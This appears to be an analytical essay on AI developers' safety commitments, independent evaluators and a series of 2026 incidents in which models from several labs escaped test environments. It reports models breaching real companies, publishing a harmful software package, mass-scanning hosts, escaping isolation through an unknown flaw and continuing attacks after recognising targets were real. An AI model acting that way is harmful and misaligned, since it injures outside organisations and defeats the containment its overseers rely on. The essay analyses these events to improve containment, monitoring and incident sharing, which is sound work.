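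Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject recommendations from its internal safety advisers, with oversight from a committee of the board. The people who would apply the clause therefore also have to worry about losing customers to the rival.

The clause may change or be dropped. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It was also introducing new monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rival without such monitoring would avoid that expense. If the new framework keeps the clause, OpenAI would probably feel the most pressure to use it for expensive safeguards like this one.

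#### For and against such clauses

The usual defence of these clauses is that restraint by one developer may only let a less careful one take the lead. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a filter that blocks the request prevents little harm. The careful developer also loses customers, which leaves it with less money for safety research and less influence over how other developers behave. A published clause with conditions may also be more honest than an absolute promise that the company would abandon under pressure.

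Critics object that each developer can use the others to justify loosening its own commitments. Each decision then seems to change little, because the danger already exists, and no developer feels responsible for the combined effect. The mouse experiment, in which more people took the money when they decided in groups of eight, suggests that this way of thinking affects behaviour even when the harm is obvious.

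The defence of conditional clauses is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal needs only one unprotected model and a second adds little. It is much less convincing for accidents. If a rival's agents could escape from their test environment, a developer's own agents are no safer, and a second insecure environment roughly doubles the chance of an escape. A conditional clause would be easier to defend if it covered only safeguards against misuse, not the containment of a developer's own models.

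### How Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firm promise to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, as Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

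Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that is very critical of the developers, but quotes two people from Anthropic on the reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it could have had to stop work while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

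Karnofsky's concern is serious, since a strict rule may do little good if it tempts people to misread the test. But Anthropic could have kept the rule and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have reduced the temptation without removing the consequence. This would not have answered Kaplan, because a company that pauses loses just as much ground when an outsider orders the pause. Competition therefore seems to be the more important reason for dropping the promise altogether.

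In at least one documented case, then, a developer loosened a commitment and a senior figure pointed to rivals. This is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise, but weaker evidence of a cascade, because Kaplan spoke about competitors' speed in general and did not identify a particular safeguard that one of them had dropped. Anthropic also rewrote its policy instead of using an existing exception.

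Gallagher predicted that the rest of the industry would follow. OpenAI's actions that summer do not fit the prediction very well. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and announced tougher safeguards, after one of its models breached Hugging Face and it found that another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI may have been responding to these events, to public pressure or to both, but Anthropic's change in February did not prevent OpenAI from tightening its rules.

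### Whether one developer's move could license another's

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy could interact even if both companies followed their own rules. Suppose OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, and Anthropic finds that its new model is dangerous and its safeguards are not good enough. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause, but the new one, as Semafor describes it, would not, because Anthropic's lead is narrow.

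Anthropic would not have to pause if OpenAI were such a close competitor. If Anthropic then released the model, OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards on the grounds that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable ones. An auditor who checked each company against its own policy might find no breach at either.

Even without its promise to pause, Anthropic would still have to choose to release the model. OpenAI's last condition would also limit the damage. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and Anthropic at 60. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could go down to 61 but no further. If Anthropic had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's move as a reason to go below 60, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter than its own.

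If a group of developers all had OpenAI's clause and kept to its conditions, they would therefore not reduce one another's safeguards to nothing. In the threshold model, each would wait for somebody else to relax first, so only an outsider or a mistake could start a cascade. But they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the market. If a newcomer had safeguards at 10, everyone else could drop to 11, although the condition about overall risk should prevent at least some of that.

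OpenAI has since proposed nearly the opposite of a conditional clause. On 30 November 2026 it called for shared limits that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They would first have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that one aim is to avoid putting careful companies at a commercial disadvantage. If every serious competitor accepted such limits, the main argument for conditional clauses would disappear. Until then, each developer can support the proposal and still keep its own exceptions.

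### Disputes over the developers' own wording

A developer can avoid a safety commitment by interpreting its own rules generously, even if no rival has lapsed. Gallagher describes three disputes over such interpretations, and the one involving xAI is the clearest because the rule contained a number.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The framework was six months late under the Seoul commitments. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts for its user than when it only talks, which is plausible, since a coding agent can change files and run programs. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher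 calls this an "honesty rate", but it is below the threshold only if it means the share of lies.)

Even if xAI's argument is sound, the company could have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. The later score of 49% doesn't by itself show whether xAI made its model more honest to meet the rule, which was the rule's purpose, or trained it to do slightly better on one particular test.

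The other two disputes are harder to judge:

- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and classified its hacking ability as high. Critics said that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
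- **Google.** In the same month it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the update still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been using the new model all along.

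None of the three companies blamed a rival, at least in the defences that Gallagher reports, so these look like separate disputes by the test for joint failure. They share a weakness, though, because each company interpreted its own rules and no independent body could settle the disagreement before the release.

The law does not fully solve this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But to comply, Anthropic wrote a separate document that Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

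Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents the law requires, because a company that risked a lawsuit over every ambitious promise would probably make fewer of them. But the separation may also let a developer weaken a voluntary promise without breaking the law. If other developers separate their documents in the same way, regulators could find them all compliant while safeguards that went beyond the law disappeared across the industry.

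### The US government's testing centre

A government body could provide the independent check that these disputes lacked. The companies' scores for sharing information depended on the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation during President Trump's second term and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department center tests advanced models, often before release.

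The position of the US government's AI-testing centre weakened considerably during 2026. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Administration officials later told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

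On 8 November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director.

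Neither account includes an example of the White House changing a test result, and governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for an attack. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether anyone had changed a result. The halt in publication is therefore a bigger problem than the reporting line, although the two together are worse than either alone. If several developers rely on the centre's tests, political pressure on it could weaken a check on all of them at once.

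Nobody might run the most important tests, either. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role remains for government evaluators if the largest companies are setting up their own internal and external evaluations. The centre might leave a difficult test to the companies' evaluators, who might assume that the government has better access to secret information and is already running the test.

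### Embedded evaluators

The developers have mainly addressed the question of who checks them by inviting evaluators into their companies. After Amodei and Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in outside organisations, but on rather different terms.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR will publish the results of its assessments, according to Anthropic's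 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

METR looks like a sound choice of evaluator, but Accenture is more questionable. Anthropic says an evaluator should be independent and hold no shares in the company it evaluates. But it pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. As a large company, Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may be harder to intimidate than a small evaluator, but it would still have a reason to avoid a report that damaged Anthropic's sales.

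#### OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
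- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also intends METR to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can use some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Evaluators usually get much less. Apollo can also test specific claims, such as the claim that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its safeguards, which is more useful than a general promise to investigate.

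Apollo still has much less access than an OpenAI employee. It can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI can also withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

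These limits matter because documents may not record how people really work. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, an inspector who read only the written rules would not have learned that controllers skipped the handovers for helicopters. An OpenAI employee who knew of a similar habit there might not be on the approved list, or might not want to mention it while the company was involved.

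The rules on publication are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know that something was missing.

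Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Apollo's published terms support the substance of his complaint, though he may have a grievance against the company. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair, and it shows how a weaker joint commitment can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it set itself.

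#### What an evaluator can change

An evaluator who finds a serious problem can't make the developer fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing needs common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities.

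Some of what Bogen asks for would require law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. This requirement would stop a developer from ending the arrangement after a bad report, and it would reduce the disadvantage of having evaluators when a rival has none. It would not by itself give evaluators the right to interview any employee they chose, so the terms of their access would still matter.

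METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a problem its methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies and lead to a common-cause failure. But METR is also better placed than either company to notice that both have the same weakness. This helps only if its agreements let it warn one developer about something it learned at the other.

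## The 2026 testing incidents and the sharing of information

An evaluator that works for several developers may discover a fault at one of them that affects them all. Irregular, a start-up that tests models' hacking ability, was in that position in late July 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment and broken into the systems of real organisations. After Anthropic found the first cases, the warning reached other developers within days, but the public took about seven weeks to learn that all four were involved.

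### What each party assumed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must find a piece of secret information on another machine. Irregular built the scenarios and the environment. Anthropic wrote the prompt for its model, Claude, and stated in it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In fact, the machines had internet access. Anthropic had also left off the filters that normally block misuse, as developers usually do when measuring a model's full ability, so isolating the environment was almost the only safeguard for real systems.

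Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and also calls it a "misconfiguration". "Misconfiguration" suggests that both companies wanted the connection closed and somebody set it up wrongly, while "misunderstanding" suggests that one company knew it could be open and the other assumed it was closed. However, Anthropic says that neither company knew about the fault before its review.

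None of the three companies has said who set up the internet connection or whose job it was to check it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also defends controlled access as sometimes critical to a realistic test, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up with customers. OpenAI (2026) mentions only a misconfiguration.

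Either Anthropic or Irregular could have caught the fault by testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs, or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic accepts this, and conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its company-wide security drive in spring 2026 had overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside partners.

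The exercises sometimes failed too. In two of the first three incidents that Anthropic reported, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and looked elsewhere. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that an exercise can be solved before they run it. An open connection is probably much more dangerous when the model has nothing left to attack inside the simulation.

### Rare breaches from a fault that may have been common

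Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which Claude had breached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved the same organisation. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic counted runs of its own models, while Irregular counted simulations it runs for several developers.

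Neither figure measures how often the connection was open. It could have been open in every run of an affected exercise, even if models hardly ever used it to attack anyone. Testing the connection would therefore probably have found the fault more easily than reading transcripts. If one run in 10,000 contains a breach, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1% chance of finding one, and would have to read nearly 30,000 for a 95% chance. Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the fault before the first run.

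Irregular had little time to read transcripts, because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with at least thousands of simulations. The breaches usually came late, after hundreds of steps, and Anthropic's breaching runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Ordinary monitoring software also raises far too many alarms during a hacking test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. These are good reasons not to depend on reading transcripts, but they don't explain why nobody made the simpler check.

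Even a determined search can miss a breach. On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought its total to seven runs. Its July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them only while assembling material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case of similar or greater severity. The other three developers have published much less about how they searched, so their totals deserve less confidence.

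Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. By September it thought its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Another stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued.

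According to Google, its Gemini model stopped in all three of its cases. The open connection gave every developer's model the same opportunity, so the harm also depended on the model. This is closer to the version of the beta-factor model in which a shared cause defeats each developer only some of the time.

### Who alerted whom

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to The Journal's *What does the OpenAI 'autonomous' hack incident tell us about AI*. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its transcripts for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, identified its first three incidents on 24 July, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at the end of the month.

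| Developer | Public disclosure | Real organisations its models breached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three, with a fourth incident disclosed in September |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | One company |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies |

Some press accounts give Irregular more of the credit. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed it had disclosed the breaches to "the relevant AI developers". But Anthropic says that it alerted Irregular, and it gives dates. Irregular's own report fits Anthropic's account, since it says the company took steps to contain the problem after working on it with one of its customers. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular,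 which then told the other developers.

The warning passed between competitors through their common supplier. It worked much better than the warnings after Davis-Besse, which never reached the control rooms where they were needed. But Irregular notified OpenAI five days after Anthropic's discovery. Irregular can finish an evaluation in two or three days, so another developer's model could have gone through the same environment in the meantime, though nothing published suggests that one did.

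#### Google's silence

Google's model breached three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had not damaged the companies, and that it had made sure all three knew about the breaches, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

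The most urgent step was to tell the companies, and Irregular had already begun warning Google's rivals, so Google's silence probably did not endanger them. But the silence misled outsiders about the extent of the problem. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had told Google about its breaches roughly a week earlier.

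A week later, on 14 August, Irregular published its report and said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made none. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would justify leaving out its name but not implying that every relevant customer had already commented publicly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess. Letting clients decide when the public hears about an evaluator's own mistake seems a fair example.

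### One scenario or three

Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario:

- In the first, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked the real company.
- In the second, Claude published a harmful software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose systems Claude then entered.
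- In the third, Claude could not reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company.

Irregular's report presents the first case as the main one. OpenAI's breach and one of Google's also involved a fictional name that matched a real one. But a matching name can't explain the software package or the scan. Irregular also wrote that the problems arose in one "evaluation set", which could contain several scenarios, so part of the conflict may be only careless wording. Anthropic's account is more detailed and deserves more weight.

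The common fault was therefore the open connection. In a sealed environment, a fictional company could have shared a real company's name without consequences. Irregular's promise to check names before every run is sensible, but such checks would have prevented only some of the breaches.

#### The critics of Irregular's report

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He is right. Someone repairing the environment needs to know that there was one fault, but counting the victims or comparing how the four developers' models behaved requires a list of separate breaches, and Irregular gave no total.

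Woodward also points out that the report has no dates for the corrective measures, no named people responsible for them and no criteria for outsiders to judge whether they had worked. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thinks Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. This judgement is harsher but hard to disagree with, because Irregular's business was to run models that might be dangerous.

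Irregular states in its post that it had ensured the affected third parties were notified. The criticism in The Record that Irregular did not say whether they had been notified therefore looks mistaken. The post is also more informative than some critics acknowledge. Its details about the short turnarounds, the rarity of the breaches and the unsuitable monitoring tools are useful to anyone who runs similar tests.

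### Ordinary supplier error or joint failure

Constantin argues that one badly configured environment would indicate a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar point in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), where he calls preventing internet access a matter of "basic control measures". On this reading, the incidents are a common kind of security lapse by a supplier, and companies usually respond by inspecting the supplier more carefully.

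Supplier error was largely the cause of the incidents, but a supplier error can also lead to a joint failure. Irregular made an ordinary mistake, and it affected four competitors because they all used Irregular. The incidents meet the test for a joint failure because the four developers' lapses would almost certainly not have coincided if each had used a separate environment. Better supplier management by one developer would have protected that developer, but it might have helped the others only if that developer shared what it found.

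The record supports the four forms of joint failure to very different degrees.

Common-cause failure has the strongest support. All four developers relied on the same company, Irregular, to contain their models, and Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches were part of one issue. A single setting may have caused all of them, but this is less certain because Irregular has not published the technical details.

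There is also good evidence of an unassigned task, at least between Anthropic and Irregular. Both needed somebody to confirm that the environment was sealed, and either could have done it, but neither did. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" fits an unassigned task better than a slip by one engineer. The other developers have said too little about their arrangements with Irregular to tell whether the same happened with them. A contract might show that Irregular had explicitly accepted the task, in which case it was assigned and Irregular failed to do it.

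The record contains no evidence of a cascade, in which one developer skips a check because a rival has skipped it. Joint erosion is possible, since Irregular worked to short deadlines and Anthropic relied on a single layer of defence. But none of the companies has published what it checked in earlier years, so they may instead have started with weak checks and kept them while the models became more capable.

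### Two incidents with other causes

#### Hugging Face

The Irish Times wrote that Irregular was at the centre of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the breach was separate from the Irregular incidents. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. An inspection for ordinary internet access could have caught Irregular's fault but might well have passed OpenAI's environment.

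OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and that search exposed the fault at Irregular. Otherwise the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer, since neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion. The disclosure therefore helped OpenAI's competitors even though their problem had a different cause. A sharing scheme that covered only faults already known to affect several developers would not have provided this benefit.

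Luck also played a part. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI did. If the victim had been a small company with no security team, there might have been no announcement, and Anthropic might have had no particular reason to look.

#### The British tests

At almost the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute found unwanted activity in its own evaluation, which had begun on 25 July. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and its prompt defined which networks they could attack. But it had not explicitly told them how they could use the open internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the others involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

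The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, while Irregular's fault went unnoticed for months. The institute's environment was deliberately open and Irregular's was supposed to be sealed, so it is slightly surprising that the institute's was easier to supervise. This may be because the institute expected internet traffic and monitored it, whereas Anthropic and Irregular thought there was none to monitor.

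OpenAI also reported that its model reused an access credential that another developer's model had left in public. The other developer's loss of control thus affected OpenAI's model, though the two companies had not coordinated. OpenAI reports no resulting harm, but checking each model separately would not reveal this kind of interaction. Evaluators who test several developers' models on the open internet would need to remove what each model leaves behind.

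The institute also disclosed more than Irregular did. According to The Record, the institute named the models, said how many incidents there were, what they involved and when they were detected, and committed to an independent review. Such disclosure may be easier for a public body than for a company, because a public body has no sales to lose.

### How long the victims waited

An information-sharing scheme among developers would not necessarily help the organisations that their models break into. In the TechRadar column *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a founder of the security company Mitiga complains that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. The column lists the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia, among the affected systems. It also says that a false tip that an Anthropic model sent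 to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

Mitiga sells security services, so its founder has an interest in making the danger to companies look large. But the complaint about delay is reasonable, because an organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords, check what was taken or warn the people whose data it holds.

The 84 days do not by themselves show that OpenAI held back information it already had, because a delay counted from the breach includes the time before the developer discovers it, which can be most of the total. The first breaches that Anthropic disclosed dated back to April, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. At least one of them therefore waited 88 days or more after the breach, longer than Australia waited to hear from OpenAI, even though Anthropic sent its notices only three days after identifying the incidents.

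Developers should report both how long they took to discover an incident and how long they then took to disclose it, because better monitoring would shorten the first interval and a deadline would shorten the second. Outsiders cannot tell which remedy would have helped more in the Australian case without knowing the date on which OpenAI realised what had happened.

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder cases, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names seems right while a weakness remains, but outsiders must then largely trust Anthropic's judgement that the cases had little effect.

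### What testing contracts could require

SC Media's column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that a contract for a security test normally defines the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping. These terms rely on the environment working as both parties believe it does. The column proposes that a developer should also have the right to ask, months later, whether its runs went through a configuration later found to be faulty. To answer, the evaluator would need a record of which version and settings it used for each run, who approved them and what had changed.

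Such a record could have helped Anthropic in July, when it searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and missed a whole set of them. Anthropic could have started with a reliable list of the runs that had used the affected environment. But the record would have to contain a measurement. If Irregular had recorded only the intended setting, each entry might have read "no internet access", and the list would have been useless. Testing the connection at the start of every run and saving the result would take little effort and be much more informative.

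After the breaches, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices. The environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also monitor runs live and end any that leave the permitted scope. Prompts should give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment. If somebody has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas a false statement that there is no internet gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

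According to a person who spoke to Semafor, Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way to contain them. This makes another breach less likely but the tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, suspects that existing best practices may not be enough for models that keep getting better at hacking. The escape at OpenAI through an unknown flaw supports his suspicion, but the Irregular breaches do not, because checks that were already well known would have stopped them.

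The conditions that Anthropic published do not require an evaluator to warn its other clients about a fault, but Irregular did. A less scrupulous evaluator might fix the problem without telling them, and one with strict confidentiality terms might stay silent for fear of a lawsuit. A standard clause could give an evaluator one day to tell every client that had used a faulty environment, without naming the client that found the fault. Each developer would give up a little secrecy but benefit from every other developer's checks.

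Developers would do better to agree on these terms together than to impose four different sets on one small company. Different requirements would make it easier to misunderstand which settings each environment should have. Somebody other than the evaluator and its clients should also test the environment occasionally, in case the common terms have a gap.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

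In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all four developers, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The agreement is voluntary, and the information members share is normally private.

It is unclear whether the agreement covered the fault at Irregular. An open connection in a supplier's test environment is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but it was not a weakness in any member's model, and a lawyer at one of the companies could reasonably have called it a supplier's configuration error. The models' actions outside the test environment fit the agreement better, since they concern a dangerous capability and how several developers' models use it.

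Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not mention the agreement in the reports they published between 30 July and 14 August. This is weak evidence that nobody used it, because a confidential exchange would leave no public trace. The order of events is slightly stronger evidence. OpenAI says it learned of its own incident from Irregular's message of 29 July, and it does not report an earlier warning from Anthropic, which had found the fault five days before. Anthropic also used its public post to encourage other developers to search their records. It may have done so privately as well, but nothing in the published record shows that the Forum helped spread the warning.

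A direct warning through the Forum could have saved a few days and reached members that had used Irregular without knowing of any breach. However, Irregular could find the affected clients more easily because it knew who they were. The Forum would be most useful when the common supplier is slow, dishonest or unaware of the problem, or when developers share a method instead of a supplier.

#### A government channel

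On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and evaluation. The practices also cover near-misses, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

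Reporting near-misses as well as breaches could be the most valuable part of sharing information. An evaluator that found an open connection before any model had used it could report it, and other evaluators could check for the same fault. If developers and evaluators report only breaches, they will hear about a fault like Irregular's roughly once in 10,000 runs.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask organisations to share details of both kinds of event with the government's AI testing centre and a security centre at the National Security Agency, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Because the practices are voluntary, a company in Google's position could still decide that a breach without damage was not worth announcing. The testing centre had also been told to stop publishing its own assessments,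 so what it learned might not reach other developers. The Mitiga column adds that the practices are written mainly for organisations that train and test AI agents, not for those the agents attack.

### Mengesha's coordination gap

In the paper on the coordination gap, Mengesha also argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm but neglect how several organisations would respond together when prevention fails. The response to the Irregular breaches partly supports this. On 4 August OpenAI still planned to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing. Irregular wrote that the industry needed better ways to coordinate and an agreed framework for sharing transcripts. Each developer decided for itself when to tell the public, and no one produced a total for all four developers.

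The same events are also a reason not to overstate the gap. Anthropic stopped its tests on the first day of its review and told Irregular four days later. Irregular told OpenAI within another two days. The companies handled this fairly well without a joint plan. The much longer delay came before anyone knew there was a problem, with about six months passing between Anthropic's earliest breach in January and its review in July. Failed prevention and poor detection did more harm here than poor coordination afterwards.

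Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would have helped with some of this. Suppose developers and evaluators had registered the following plan for any supposedly sealed environment that turns out to have internet access:

1. Whoever finds the fault tells the evaluator within 24 hours, and the evaluator immediately stops all tests in that environment.
2. The evaluator tells every client that used it within another 24 hours.
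3. Each client searches its records and notifies any affected organisation as soon as it can identify it.
4. Within 30 days of the discovery, a public body announces how many developers and outside organisations were affected.

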